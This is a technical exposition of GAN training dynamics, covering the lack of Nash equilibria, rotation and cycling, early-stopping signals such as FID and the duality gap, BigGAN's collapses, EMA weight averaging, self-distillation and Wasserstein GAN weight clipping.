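When the generator of a Dirac-GAN already matches the data, at $\theta=0$, the loss is $2f(0)$ for any discriminator slope $\psi$. The discriminator therefore has no gradient and keeps any slope left over from earlier training, which pushes the generator off the data. The discriminator starts to correct its slope only after the generator has moved away, so the two overshoot endlessly, as in the bilinear game.

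Mescheder and colleagues argue that images behave the same way. If real images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible images, then once the generator has matched that surface, the loss depends only on the discriminator's scores on it, not on how steeply the scores change at right angles to it. Suppose every real photograph has a pure black border and the generator has learned to draw one. A discriminator whose score changes with the border's brightness then has the same loss as one that ignores the border, but it sends the generator a gradient that changes the border.

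Real data usually have some thickness, which restores a little friction. Let the data have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the generator output $\theta+\sigma z$. For the classic loss, the eigenvalues become

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\pm i\sqrt{\frac14-\frac{\sigma^4}{16}}$$

Mescheder and colleagues derived this formula for noise added as a remedy, but the mathematics is the same if the spread is in the data itself. Combining the formula with the learning-rate limit from their 2017 paper gives the following figures for simultaneous steps.

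| Spread of the data, $\sigma$ | Largest stable step size | Steps to cut the distance tenfold, at the best step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | about 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | about 184,000 |

So the two theorems are compatible. Convergence is guaranteed for data with nonzero thickness, but it can take impractically long when the data is thin.

Some unregularised GANs can still be stable on thin data. Mescheder and colleagues identify two kinds of stable equilibrium that such GANs may have, although they could not say when these exist for high-dimensional data. In their 2018 experiments on two-dimensional data, unregularised training settled at one of these kinds of equilibrium. On large image datasets, including the 1,000-class ImageNet, unregularised training quickly led to mode collapse.

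### Games with no Nash equilibrium

Both analyses assume that an equilibrium exists. One does if the generator can reproduce the data exactly. It consists of that generator and a discriminator that gives every input the same score. Changing the generator alone can't reduce its loss, because a constant discriminator gives all generators the same loss. Changing the discriminator alone can't reduce its loss either, because the real and generated distributions are identical.

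Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, object that practical generators don't meet this condition, because normalisation and other constraints on the network prevent them from matching the data perfectly. A generator that reproduced the training set exactly would only have memorised it.

In their main example, the data have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma>1$. The generator outputs $wz+u$, where $z$ is standard normal noise and $|w|$ can't exceed 1, so its samples always have too little spread. The closest match is $w=1$, $u=0$. For $\sigma=2$, the best discriminator against this generator gives a sample at 0 a probability of 0.33 of being real and a sample at 2 a probability of 0.69, since real samples are relatively more common away from the centre. With this discriminator fixed, the generator can lower its loss by shifting its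 output in either direction. The best generator is therefore at a maximum of its loss with respect to $u$, but a Nash equilibrium requires a minimum.

The same happens at every other permitted setting. Once the discriminator is optimal, the generator's loss curves strictly downwards in $u$, so it has no minimum. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove this for the classic loss in any number of dimensions, for a Wasserstein loss based on squared distances, and for the ordinary Wasserstein loss in one dimension. But if the generator's samples have too much spread instead of too little, the best generator under the two Wasserstein losses is part of a Nash equilibrium.

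To test real networks, they trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of faces (CelebA) for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for up to 10,000 more steps. The generator's loss could not have fallen at a Nash equilibrium, but in all six runs it fell rapidly from the start, and the images lost their quality. This shows that the trained generators and discriminators weren't at a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't show that these games lack one.

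Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker solution concept, the *proximal equilibrium*, in which the discriminator may respond to the generator's move but pays for moving far. It is a Nash equilibrium of the modified loss

$$V_\lambda(G,D)=\max_{\tilde D}\;V(G,\tilde D)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\tilde D-D\|^2$$

where the distance compares the two discriminators' input gradients on real data. As $\lambda$ grows, the discriminator loses its freedom to respond and the definition approaches the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At $\lambda=0$ the discriminator responds without limit, and the solution is the generator with the lowest loss against its best opponent. When they repeated the test with $\lambda=0.1$, the loss and the images changed little in five of the six runs. In the sixth, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty trained on faces, the loss still fell, but by about a third as much as before. For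 Wasserstein losses they also prove, under convexity assumptions, that the best generator belongs to a proximal equilibrium.

### Loops and false resting points

A non-convex game can also lack a saddle point when the minimising and maximising problems each have a solution. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex-Non-Concave Min-Max Optimization*, give the example

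$$f(x,y)=\frac{x^4}{4}-\frac{x^2}{2}+xy$$

If $x$ moves first, it must choose 0, because otherwise $y$ can raise $xy$ without limit. The value is then 0. If $y$ moves first, its best choice is also 0, but $x$ responds with 1 or −1, and the value is $-\tfrac14$. If the game had a saddle point, both orders of play would give the same value, so it has none. Zhang, Poupart and Yu prove that this can't happen in quadratic games, the usual test cases, which have a saddle point whenever both orders of play have a solution.

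Gradient descent-ascent on this function never settles. In continuous time, eliminating $y$ gives $\ddot x=(1-3x^2)\dot x-x$. After rescaling, this is the van der Pol equation, a 1920s model of electrical circuits. Every path that doesn't start at the origin approaches the same closed loop, on which $x$ swings between about −1.16 and 1.16. Even a path that starts very close to the origin moves out to this loop, whereas in the bilinear game it would stay in a small orbit.

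Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, found cycles in a broader class of games, called hidden bilinear games. Each player controls the parameters of a smooth function, as a GAN's players control the weights of a network, and the payoffs depend only on the outputs of these functions, through a bilinear game. In the simplest version, each player has two strategies, and its function outputs the probability of playing one of them. These probabilities are $p$ and $q$ at the equilibrium.

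The outcome depends on where training starts. If neither function is at a stationary point and each player's gradient path passes through its equilibrium probability, the continuous-time motion conserves an energy-like quantity and repeats exactly. With more strategies, the motion can be *Poincaré recurrent*, which means that from almost every start it repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it began. When the players update simultaneously in finite steps and the functions are sigmoids, the energy never decreases, so training can't approach the equilibrium.

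From other starting points, the parameters can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium of the game. A player's gradient is its function's slope multiplied by a term from the opponent, so a player stops moving wherever its own function is flat. Flokas and colleagues construct functions for which a region of starting points leads to such a *spurious equilibrium*. Training then appears to have converged, although neither player has reached its equilibrium probability.

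In the two-strategy game, the outputs averaged over time do converge to $p$ and $q$ from the starts that produce cycles. This averages the outputs of many networks, which is different from using one network with averaged weights. The results also leave out the curvature $f''(0)$ that slows the motion in the classic GAN, because the players' outputs enter the game linearly, as in a Wasserstein GAN.

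### Rotation and curvature in trained GANs

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether trained GANs rotate as the toy examples do. They trained one GAN with the non-saturating loss and one with a Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty on each of three datasets: a one-dimensional mixture of two normal distributions, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

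One of their tools, the *path-angle*, needs only gradients. They drew a straight line through parameter space from the random starting point to the run's best-scoring parameters and slightly beyond. At points along the line, they computed the cosine of the angle between the line and the gradient vector field. If the equilibrium only attracts, the cosine changes from 1 to −1 as the line passes it. If the field only rotates, the cosine is close to 0 except for a bump near the best-scoring parameters. If it does both, the curve has a bump and a change of sign.

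Every trained model showed the bump. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bump came with a change of sign, so the training dynamics combined attraction and rotation. Many of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalues had large imaginary parts, which confirmed the rotation. These eigenvalues clustered close to the imaginary axis under the non-saturating loss, while the penalised Wasserstein loss spread them towards the stable side. Most of the end points were stable. The Wasserstein GAN on the mixture ended at an unstable point, but its samples were about as good as those from the stable ones.

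They then examined the curvature of each player's own loss with the other player held fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, neither loss can curve downwards in any direction. The generator's loss curved downwards in at least one direction in all six models, so the generator had stopped at a saddle point of its own loss. The discriminator had also stopped at a saddle point of its own loss in the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10. These were working GANs, with inception scores of 7.33 and 7.65 on CIFAR-10, which were respectable for 2019.

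The measurements also show that the trained GANs weren't at the equilibrium in Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, where the generator's loss has no curvature. Farnia and Ozdaglar's example suggests that the loss would curve downward for a generator that can't quite match the data. However, the sample is small, and most of the reported runs used a variant of Adam with an extra look-ahead step. Berard and colleagues report very similar observations with ordinary Adam, except that it sometimes ended at unstable points.

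Evidence from larger and more recent models is less direct. In *UCD*, Xia, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied GANs that generate 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images for a given class label. They showed the discriminator real images with different labels and checked whether the correct label scored highest. They argue that a discriminator close to equilibrium should pass this test. In a strong baseline derived from Huang and colleagues' model, the correct label was among the top three only about 10% of the time and among the top ten about 20%. They conclude that GANs rarely get near a Nash equilibrium in practice.

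This test is weak support for the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The argument requires the discriminator to score a real image with a wrong label as fake, and it can learn to do that only if the generator sometimes produces such an image under that label. At an exact equilibrium the generator never does, so the discriminator could give the pair any score. The proposed discriminator also trains on a classification loss, which would raise its accuracy on the test with or without a better equilibrium. The improvement in the images is easier to trust, with the best version reaching an FID of 1.47.

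Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025) report another indirect sign in *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization*. Their optimizer estimates the rotating part of the gradient vector field from recent steps and corrects for it. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, it improved FID by up to 30% over Adam. If the correction works as intended, rotation was lowering the quality of those GANs' output, though the GANs were small.

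### Stable points that are not Nash equilibria

A generator can stay at a point from which it could lower its loss because the discriminator's updates keep changing the generator's loss surface. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off a stationary saddle, but it stays near the centre if the saddle rotates fast enough, because each downhill direction turns uphill before the ball has gone far.

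Farnia and Ozdaglar's example illustrates this numerically. Suppose $w$ stays at its limit of 1 and the discriminator's score is a quadratic function of $x$, a family that includes the optimal discriminator. With the classic loss and $\sigma=2$, linearising the motion of the generator's shift $u$ and the discriminator's tilt gives eigenvalues of about $-0.07\pm0.28i$. Training that starts nearby therefore spirals in to $u=0$, the best available generator, although the game has no Nash equilibrium. If the discriminator were frozen, the generator would drift away from this point, as it did in the experiments on digits and faces.

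There are good reasons not to make the Nash equilibrium the goal of GAN training. It may not exist, and trained GANs can produce good images without reaching it. Its definition also holds the discriminator fixed, even though the discriminator's response is what keeps the generator in place. Jin and colleagues' local minimax points and the proximal equilibrium both allow for that response, so they better describe where a good GAN could stop.

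Stability alone is not a sufficient goal, because bad solutions can also be stable. Flokas and colleagues' spurious equilibria are one example. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) gives another, in an exactly solvable model. The model's equilibria form a continuous set that includes both perfect recovery of the data's structure and total failure. An eigenvalue condition determines whether training is drawn towards the set near a given point, but to first order nothing moves the parameters along the set from a bad equilibrium to a good one.

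## Early stopping and weight averaging

A GAN can produce good images without its training ever converging, so one remedy is to keep a good generator from partway through training. Early stopping saves snapshots of the networks during training, scores each one and keeps the best. Weight averaging maintains a second copy of the generator whose weights are averaged over training. In their usual form, neither method changes the training steps, so they limit the damage from instability but don't stop the parameters from circling, drifting or collapsing.

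### Why the losses don't show when to stop

In supervised learning, the loss on held-out data falls and then rises once the network starts to memorise its training set, so the best snapshot is the one with the lowest held-out loss. A GAN has no such curve, because each network's loss depends on its opponent. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, trained a classic GAN on a ring of two-dimensional clusters, with settings chosen to make it converge, suffer mode collapse or diverge. In all three cases, the discriminator's loss fell, the generator's rose, and both levelled off. The average loss was much lower in the diverging run than in the converging one, so choosing the snapshot with the lowest loss would have favoured the diverging run.

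The discriminator's loss on held-out data isn't a reliable signal for when to stop training either. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a family of large GANs for ImageNet. Before any collapse, the discriminators classified over 98% of the training images correctly but only 50–55% of the validation images, no better than guessing. The discriminators were badly overfitted by the standards of supervised learning, but the generators trained with them were the best of their time.

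### Stopping signals

The usual signal for early stopping is FID, computed at regular intervals. Each score takes a fair amount of compute because it typically needs 10,000 to 50,000 generated images. A generator that copied the training set would get an almost perfect score if the reference images came from that set. Using held-out reference images reduces the reward for copying but doesn't reveal it, because a large training set has nearly the same mean and covariance as the held-out set.

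FID also inherits the biases of Inception, which was trained on ImageNet. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, note that discriminators pretrained on ImageNet lower FID by more than they improve the images. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* gives an example on photographs of faces. StyleGAN2-ADA had an FID of 4.00, and ProjectedGAN, which uses pretrained features in its discriminator, had an FID of 3.90. When an untrained network replaced Inception in the metric, the distance was 1.6 for StyleGAN2-ADA and 79 for ProjectedGAN.

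Picking the snapshot with the lowest of many scores introduces a further bias, because that score is partly due to luck in the sampling. Scoring the chosen snapshot again on fresh samples removes this bias.

Another signal is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move the generated samples to turn them into the real ones. For $n$ samples of each it is

$$W_1=\min_{\pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-y_{\pi(i)}\|$$

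where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing real samples $x$ with generated samples $y$. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, computed it from 2,048 samples of each kind every 2,000 steps, on two-dimensional data. It suits such toy problems better than images. In $d$ dimensions, halving the sampling error can take about $2^d$ times as many samples, and a picture shifted by a few pixels may be far from the original although it looks the same. The critic of a Wasserstein GAN estimates this distance during training, with an accuracy that depends on how the critic is constrained.

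The duality gap comes from game theory and needs no pretrained classifier. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed it as a GAN's equivalent of a test loss. For a loss $M$ with generator parameters $u$ and discriminator parameters $v$,

$$\mathrm{DG}(u,v)=\max_{v'}M(u,v')-\min_{u'}M(u',v)$$

The first term is the loss after the discriminator's best reply to the current generator, and the second is the loss after the generator's best reply to the current discriminator. The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If the networks have unlimited capacity and the loss is half the classic one, the gap is also at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data, because the first term equals $-\log2$ plus that divergence and the second is at most $-\log2$. The second term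 has this bound because a generator that copied the data would keep the loss at or below $-\log2$.

Finding the exact best replies is infeasible for neural networks, so Grnarova and colleagues estimate them. They copy each network, train the copy for a fixed number of steps against its frozen opponent, and take the difference between the two resulting losses. They use separate data to train the GAN, train the copies and measure the losses. In the bilinear game, the estimate after $k$ steps of size $\gamma$ is exactly $k\gamma(x^2+y^2)$. This estimate stays constant if the parameters circle the saddle point, grows if they spiral outwards, and falls only if they approach it.

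In one test, the data lay on a flat surface in three-dimensional space, where an unregularised GAN collapses after about 50,000 steps. The estimated gap fell, stayed low until step 40,000 and then rose, so a practitioner using it to decide when to stop would have stopped between steps 20,000 and 40,000. On CIFAR-10, the estimate took 27 seconds to compute, compared with 120 for FID. For simulated maps of cosmic matter, which don't resemble photographs, the gap's correlation with errors in the power spectrum was 0.71, compared with 0.34 for FID.

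However, the estimated gap can be close to zero at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, because gradient steps don't leave any point where the gradient is zero. Sidheekh and colleagues found that the estimate was close to zero in mode collapse and divergence as well as in convergence. To fix this, they add random noise, similar in size to the spread of the weights, to the copies' weights before training them. The revised gap stayed clearly above zero in the failed runs. The original estimate doesn't always miss mode collapse, since Grnarova and colleagues had measured a positive gap for a generator stuck on a single digit.

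The gap is also least reliable for unregularised GANs, where early stopping matters most. In a comparison of GANs on CIFAR-10, its correlation with FID was 0.87 to 0.94 for the three regularised versions but only 0.32 for the unregularised one. The gap's first term, which measures only the generator, had a correlation of 0.88 for the unregularised version. The full gap can also be positive when the samples are good, because a good generator may still be able to lower its loss against a frozen discriminator, as in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes a later "proximal" version of the gap, intended for GANs in general.

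Two other methods use such signals to change training. In *Generative Minimization Networks*, Grnarova, Kilcher and colleagues (2021) trained both networks to minimize the estimated gap, which turns the saddle point of the bilinear game into a minimum. *Deciding When to Switch* (2026) applies stopping rules within a run, training one player at a time. The generator's turn ends when a sequential statistical test indicates that the frozen discriminator no longer separates real from generated samples well enough.

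### BigGAN's collapses

The BigGAN experiments of 2018 are the most detailed record of early stopping at scale. Brock and colleagues enlarged an existing ImageNet GAN in stages, and training collapsed earlier as the images improved. For the runs that collapsed, they reported scores from checkpoints saved just before the collapse.

| Batch size | Channels per layer (relative) | Step of collapse | FID |
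|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | none by 1,000,000 | 15.30 |
| 1,024 | 64 | none by 1,000,000 | 14.88 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 732,000 | 12.39 |
| 2,048 | 96 | 295,000 | 9.54 |
| 2,048, with architectural changes | 96 | 165,000 | 8.51 |

The last two rows are averages over eight random starts. The final setup collapsed at 165,000 ± 13,000 steps. Sample quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps.

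Brock and colleagues searched the weights, gradients and losses for a warning of collapse. The most informative statistics were the largest singular values of each weight matrix. In a few generator layers, usually including the first, these values grew throughout training and exploded at collapse, but no particular value showed that collapse was near. Capping the singular values prevented the explosion but not the collapse, so their growth was probably a symptom of collapse, not its cause. The discriminator's loss approached zero and jumped only at collapse, too late to be a warning.

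*Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs* (2019) reports a different sign of mode collapse in GANs that rescale the discriminator's weight matrices to a largest singular value of about 1. Many of the other singular values also stayed close to 1 in runs without mode collapse, but a large number dropped in runs with it. The drop and the collapse always occurred together in the paper's experiments, so the drop is useful for detecting mode collapse, but the results don't show that it comes early enough to predict it.

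Brock and colleagues also failed to prevent collapse by going back 10,000 or 20,000 steps and resuming training with different settings. Doubling the learning rates caused immediate collapse, even though the doubled rates were normally safe at the start of a run. Lowering only the discriminator's rate also caused immediate collapse. Lowering only the generator's rate delayed collapse, sometimes by more than 100,000 steps, but the images stopped improving or slowly got worse. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed at once and the discriminator's loss rose above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. When they froze the generator, the discriminator remained stable. The discriminator therefore has to keep up with the generator, although giving it more steps wasn't enough to prevent collapse.

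The R1 penalty at its recommended strength of 10 prevented collapse but cut the inception score by 45%. At a strength of 1, the weakest that still prevented sudden collapse, it cut the score by 20%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units in the discriminator, had a similar effect. Brock and colleagues concluded that it was better to constrain the GAN lightly, let it collapse and use the last good snapshot.

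That conclusion applies to their networks and data. On a dataset of 292 million images, about two orders of magnitude larger than ImageNet, the same design stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. Stabilising training also appears to sacrifice less image quality than it once did. Hyun and colleagues train with approximate versions of both R1 and R2 and reach an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, compared with the 6.95 they list for BigGAN. The designs differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the penalties, but it does show that a GAN with a penalised discriminator can produce high-quality images.

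### Large GANs in 2025 and 2026

Recent large GANs differ in how much they depend on early stopping. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a generator and discriminator with a combined 16 billion parameters or so, both initialised from a pretrained image and video model. They took the averaged generator after 350 updates on images, before quality began to degrade, and then trained it on video for 300 more. An approximate R1 penalty was also critical for preventing collapse, so early stopping alone was not enough at this scale.

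Hyun and colleagues trained from random weights and relied more on preventing divergence. When they enlarged the networks without changing the learning rate, training often diverged. Their rule reduces the learning rate in proportion to the number of channels, so that each step changes the outputs by a similar amount at every size. With this rule, four model sizes trained successfully for a fixed 50,000 steps, and larger models had better FID, measured every 10,000 steps, for most of the run. Their largest model trained for three times as many passes through the data, and they expect longer training to improve it further. These runs ended because they reached a preset length, not because collapse was approaching.

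### Averaging the generator's weights

An exponential moving average, or EMA, is a second copy of the generator's weights that moves a small way towards the current weights after every step:

$$\bar\theta_t=\beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

The decay $\beta$ is slightly below 1, and the average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, or about 1,000 for $\beta=0.999$. Only the averaged generator produces the final samples. According to *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, Progressive GAN introduced the practice to GAN training in 2017, and it became standard in most leading models.

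Its effect on a circling run is easy to calculate. If the parameters move around a circle of radius $r$ and turn by $\omega$ radians per step, their average eventually follows a circle of radius

$$\bar r=\frac{(1-\beta)\,r}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+2\beta(1-\cos\omega)}}\approx\frac{1-\beta}{\omega}\,r$$

where the approximation holds if $1-\beta$ is much smaller than $\omega$ and $\omega$ is itself small. Alternating steps of size 0.1 in the bilinear game turn by about 0.1 radian each. With $\beta=0.999$, the averaged orbit has a hundredth of the original radius, while the underlying run still circles at full size. A decay of 0.99 shrinks the orbit to a tenth, and 0.9999 to a thousandth. A longer average takes longer to forget its starting point, though. At 0.999, the starting weights still have a 37% share after 1,000 steps, and it takes about 4,600 steps to bring this down to 1%.

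Yazıcı and colleagues proved in continuous time that the averaged orbit shrinks as $\beta$ approaches 1 but never disappears. A uniform average over all steps does converge in this game, so in theory it should be better than an EMA, but it did worse in real GANs. On CIFAR-10 in 2018, FID was 16.84 without averaging, 16.59 with a uniform average from step 100,000 and 12.56 with an EMA. The uniform average got worse as it covered more steps, which Yazıcı and colleagues attribute to the weights moving from one region to another. An EMA gradually reduces the influence of weights from earlier regions. In separate runs, raising the decay from 0.9 to 0.9999 steadily lowered FID from 17.82 to 12.91.

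These gains don't prove that the GANs were circling, because averaging also smooths the random movement caused by training on small batches. Averaging also doesn't turn a bad solution into a good one. On small ImageNet images, EMA improved FID from 24.59 to 21.83, but most objects were unrecognisable with or without it.

Averaging can't make a diverging run converge, because the average follows the run's parameters. In the bilinear game, simultaneous steps of size 0.1 spiral outwards, and after 2,000 steps the parameters are about 21,000 times as far from the saddle point as at the start. An EMA with decay 0.999 is about a hundred times closer than the current parameters, but it is still 210 times as far away as the starting point, and its distance grows at the same rate. Yazıcı and colleagues proved that this holds generally near an equilibrium. Training with an EMA has the same eigenvalues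 there as training without it, along with additional eigenvalues equal to the decay $\beta$. Since $\beta$ is below 1, the average is stable exactly when the underlying training is stable. BigGAN's runs collapsed even though Brock and colleagues evaluated an EMA with a decay of 0.9999.

### Feeding the average back into training

*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (SD-GAN), published in 2026, turns the averaged generator from a bystander into a teacher. Both generators receive the same noise vector, and the one in training pays a cost for producing a different image:

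$$L_G=L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{SD}}\big(G(z),G_{\text{EMA}}(z)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual generator loss, and $L_{\text{SD}}$ compares the two images, normally through the features of a pretrained network. The gradient of this objective updates only the active generator.

The Dirac-GAN shows why this can work where passive averaging can't. Alongside the generator's $\theta$ and the discriminator's $\psi$, let $\phi$ be the average of $\theta$, and let the cost be $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\theta-\phi)^2$. Near the equilibrium, in continuous time,

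$$\dot\theta=-\eta_G\big(c\psi+\alpha(\theta-\phi)\big),\qquad\dot\psi=\eta_D c\theta,\qquad\dot\phi=\eta_\phi(\theta-\phi)$$

where $\eta_G$ and $\eta_D$ are the learning rates, $\eta_\phi=1-\beta$, and $c$ is the slope of the loss at zero. The eigenvalues solve

$$\lambda^3+(\eta_G\alpha+\eta_\phi)\lambda^2+\eta_G\eta_Dc^2\lambda+\eta_G\eta_D\eta_\phi c^2=0$$

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test for such polynomials, every root has a negative real part if all the coefficients are positive and the product of the middle two exceeds the last. Here the product exceeds the last coefficient by $\eta_G^2\eta_Dc^2\alpha$, which is positive for any $\alpha>0$. Without the new penalty, this difference is zero and the players circle forever. The penalty acts as friction on the generator, because a moving generator is always ahead of its own average.

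With friction, part of the motion still decays slowly. With $c=\alpha=1$, both learning rates at 0.1 and $\beta=0.999$, the rotating part shrinks tenfold in about 46 steps, while the remaining part takes about 2,300. Meanwhile, the generator is close to the correct value, but its teacher still reflects old errors, and the discriminator must keep a nonzero slope to offset the teacher's pull. The proof covers only this linearised game, so the evidence for large networks is experimental. The table compares averaged generators in every column and includes the scores from the original publications for reference.

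| GAN and data | Published FID | Reproduced FID | FID with SD-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2-ADA, faces | 4.30 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| ProjectedGAN, faces | 3.39 | 3.90 | 3.15 |
| StyleNAT, faces | 2.05 | 2.17 | 2.27 |
| ProjectedGAN, churches | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.91 |
| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet at 64 by 64 | 1.51 | 2.24 | 2.02 |

SD-GAN beat the reproduced baseline in four of these five cases but beat the published score in only the first two. The size of the benefit is uncertain because attempts to reproduce the original scores failed. The evidence for steadier training is more direct. For fixed noise vectors, StyleGAN2-ADA's faces changed about 21% less from one checkpoint to another with SD-GAN.

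The feature-based version adds 51–59% to training time for the two convolutional GANs. On faces, ProjectedGAN with SD-GAN matched its baseline after about a third of the training images, and so in about half the time. Comparing pixels instead adds only 12–18% and usually keeps much of the gain. Because the features are pretrained, the method may also partly optimise FID's own biases. Using features from StyleGAN2-ADA's discriminator instead gave almost the same FID, 3.52, but there was no improvement over the baseline when the score was computed with features from an untrained network.

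## Weight clipping in Wasserstein GANs

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changes the loss, whereas early stopping and weight averaging usually leave the game unchanged. Its method, WGAN, gives the generator a new distance to minimise and clips the critic's weights to keep the critic within limits that the distance requires. The distance and the clipping should be judged separately, because a distance can be well founded even if the method of enforcing its constraint is poor.

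### A distance that keeps its slope

The classic GAN's generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence when the discriminator is optimal, but this divergence is little help when real and generated data don't overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues showed this with two parallel line segments. The real data form a vertical segment of points $(0,Z)$, with $Z$ uniform between 0 and 1. The generator has one parameter, $\theta$, and outputs $(\theta,Z)$, the same segment moved sideways by $\theta$.

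If $\theta$ isn't zero, the segments share no points. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two and averages the results. Each distribution is twice as dense as the mixture on its own segment, so both comparisons give $\log 2$, and the divergence is $\log 2$. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the generated points must move on average to match the real ones. Each must move at least $|\theta|$, and moving them all straight across achieves this, so the distance is $|\theta|$.

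| Measure | $\theta\neq0$ | $\theta=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | $\lvert\theta\rvert$ | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | $\log 2$, about 0.69 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | 0 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0 |

In the Dirac-GAN, where the data and the generator are each a single point, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same at $\theta=10$ and $\theta=0.001$, so its gradient gives the generator no direction to move in. The Wasserstein distance has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at the solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same comparison for two single points.

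More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for any feedforward generator with ordinary noise, the Wasserstein distance is continuous in the generator's parameters and has a gradient almost everywhere. The Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler divergences do not always have these properties.

### The dual formula and its constraint

Searching over all ways of moving the points is impractical for images. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used an equivalent formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual:

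$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g)=\max_{\|f\|_L\le1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[f(G(z))]$$

The function $f$ is the critic. The Lipschitz constraint $\|f\|_L\le1$ requires the critic's scores for any two inputs to differ by no more than the distance between the inputs.

For the parallel lines with $\theta>0$, a critic that multiplies the horizontal coordinate by $-a$ scores real points 0 and generated points $-a\theta$, a gap of $a\theta$. Raising $a$ would widen this gap without limit, but the Lipschitz constraint keeps $a$ from exceeding 1, so the largest gap is $\theta$, the correct distance. No other permitted critic does better, because each generated point is $\theta$ away from the real point at the same height, and their scores can differ by at most that distance.

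If the limit on the critic's slope is $K$ instead of 1, the formula gives $K$ times the distance. This constant factor doesn't change the generator's optimum, so weight clipping only has to keep the slope within some fixed limit, whose value needn't be known.

The formula also gives a reason to train the critic more fully than the discriminator in a classic GAN, which leaves the generator with almost no gradient when it is nearly perfect. In a WGAN, the gradient of the distance is the gradient through the best critic, so a better critic should give the generator a more useful signal.

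### The algorithm

Arjovsky and colleagues used the same settings in all their experiments:

1. Draw 64 real examples and 64 noise vectors.
2. Move the critic's weights one step to raise its average score on real examples minus its average score on generated ones. The optimizer is RMSProp, with a learning rate of 0.00005.
3. Clip the weights: set any weight above 0.01 to 0.01 and any weight below −0.01 to −0.01.
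4. Do steps 1 to 3 five times in all.
5. Draw 64 new noise vectors and move the generator one RMSProp step to raise the critic's average score on its samples.
6. Start again from step 1.

RMSProp divides each component of the gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weight with a steady gradient moves about 0.00005 per step, however large the gradient is. Starting from zero, the weight reaches the clipping limit in about 200 critic steps, or 40 generator steps.

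"Wasserstein GAN" uses RMSProp because training sometimes became unstable when the critic used Adam with momentum, or when learning rates were high. In the unstable periods, Adam's step usually pointed against the current gradient. The paper suggests momentum as a possible cause, since the critic's loss keeps changing as the generator trains.

### Weight clipping is not gradient clipping

Weight clipping restricts the functions that the critic can represent by changing the weights after an update. Gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient before an update, limits how far the weights move in one step. The weights can still move arbitrarily far over many steps, so gradient clipping does not limit the critic's slope. In the parallel-lines example, it would only slow the growth of $a$.

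*Weight-Space Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses both weight clipping and gradient clipping in the same model, with a separate limit for each. The two terms are sometimes confused. *Forecasting Voltage Time Series under Anomalies Using a WGAN Model* (2026) describes a Lipschitz penalty as a replacement for "gradient clipping", although the original WGAN clipped weights. Weight clipping can sometimes replace gradient clipping. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025) describes a GAN that clips its weights to give its gradients a known bound, whereas private training otherwise clips the gradients themselves.

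### The claims of 2017

Arjovsky and colleagues claimed that the critic's loss tracks sample quality and that training is more stable. They tested both claims on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of bedrooms.

In two runs with different generators, the WGAN loss fell as the images improved. In a third, with learning rates set too high, neither the loss nor the images changed. The corresponding estimate from classic GANs often stayed near $\log 2$ or rose while the images improved. A loss that tracks image quality would remove much of the need for the external signals that other GANs rely on to decide when to stop training.

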